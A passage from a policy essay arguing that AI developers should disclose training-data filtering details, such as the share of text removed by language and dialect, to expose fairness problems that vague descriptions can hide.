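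Descriptions of filtering can also omit large differences. Suppose two developers start with the same 50 billion tokens of Nigerian English from Common Crawl. If one filters out 2% and the other 20%, they keep 49 billion and 40 billion tokens. Both can truthfully say that they used Common Crawl and filtered it for quality, although one discarded ten times as much of the dialect.

Orr's criticism is strongest for fairness. It is weaker for copyright, because a newspaper needs a good list of domains more than an explanation of how the crawler prioritized sites. California's law already requires developers to give some reasons, but they can answer in a few general words.

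A better rule could require developers to publish a few measurements and keep a record of the decisions behind them:

- how the crawler ranks pages, in general terms
- the share of text that each major filter removed, by language and, where possible, by dialect
- the large sources that the team considered and rejected
- the instructions it gave to raters
- a dated note of the reason for each major choice, written at the time

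Some information about training would be safer to publish than the rest. The percentage of text a filter removed is a plain fact, so a law that requires companies to disclose it should be easier to defend under the First Amendment than one that makes them assess their own bias. Publishing that percentage also gives rivals little help, because they can't reconstruct the filter from it. The filter's code and the team's notes are more sensitive, so a regulator or an outside assessor could inspect them in confidence to find out whether the team kept the filter knowing that it removed text in a dialect.
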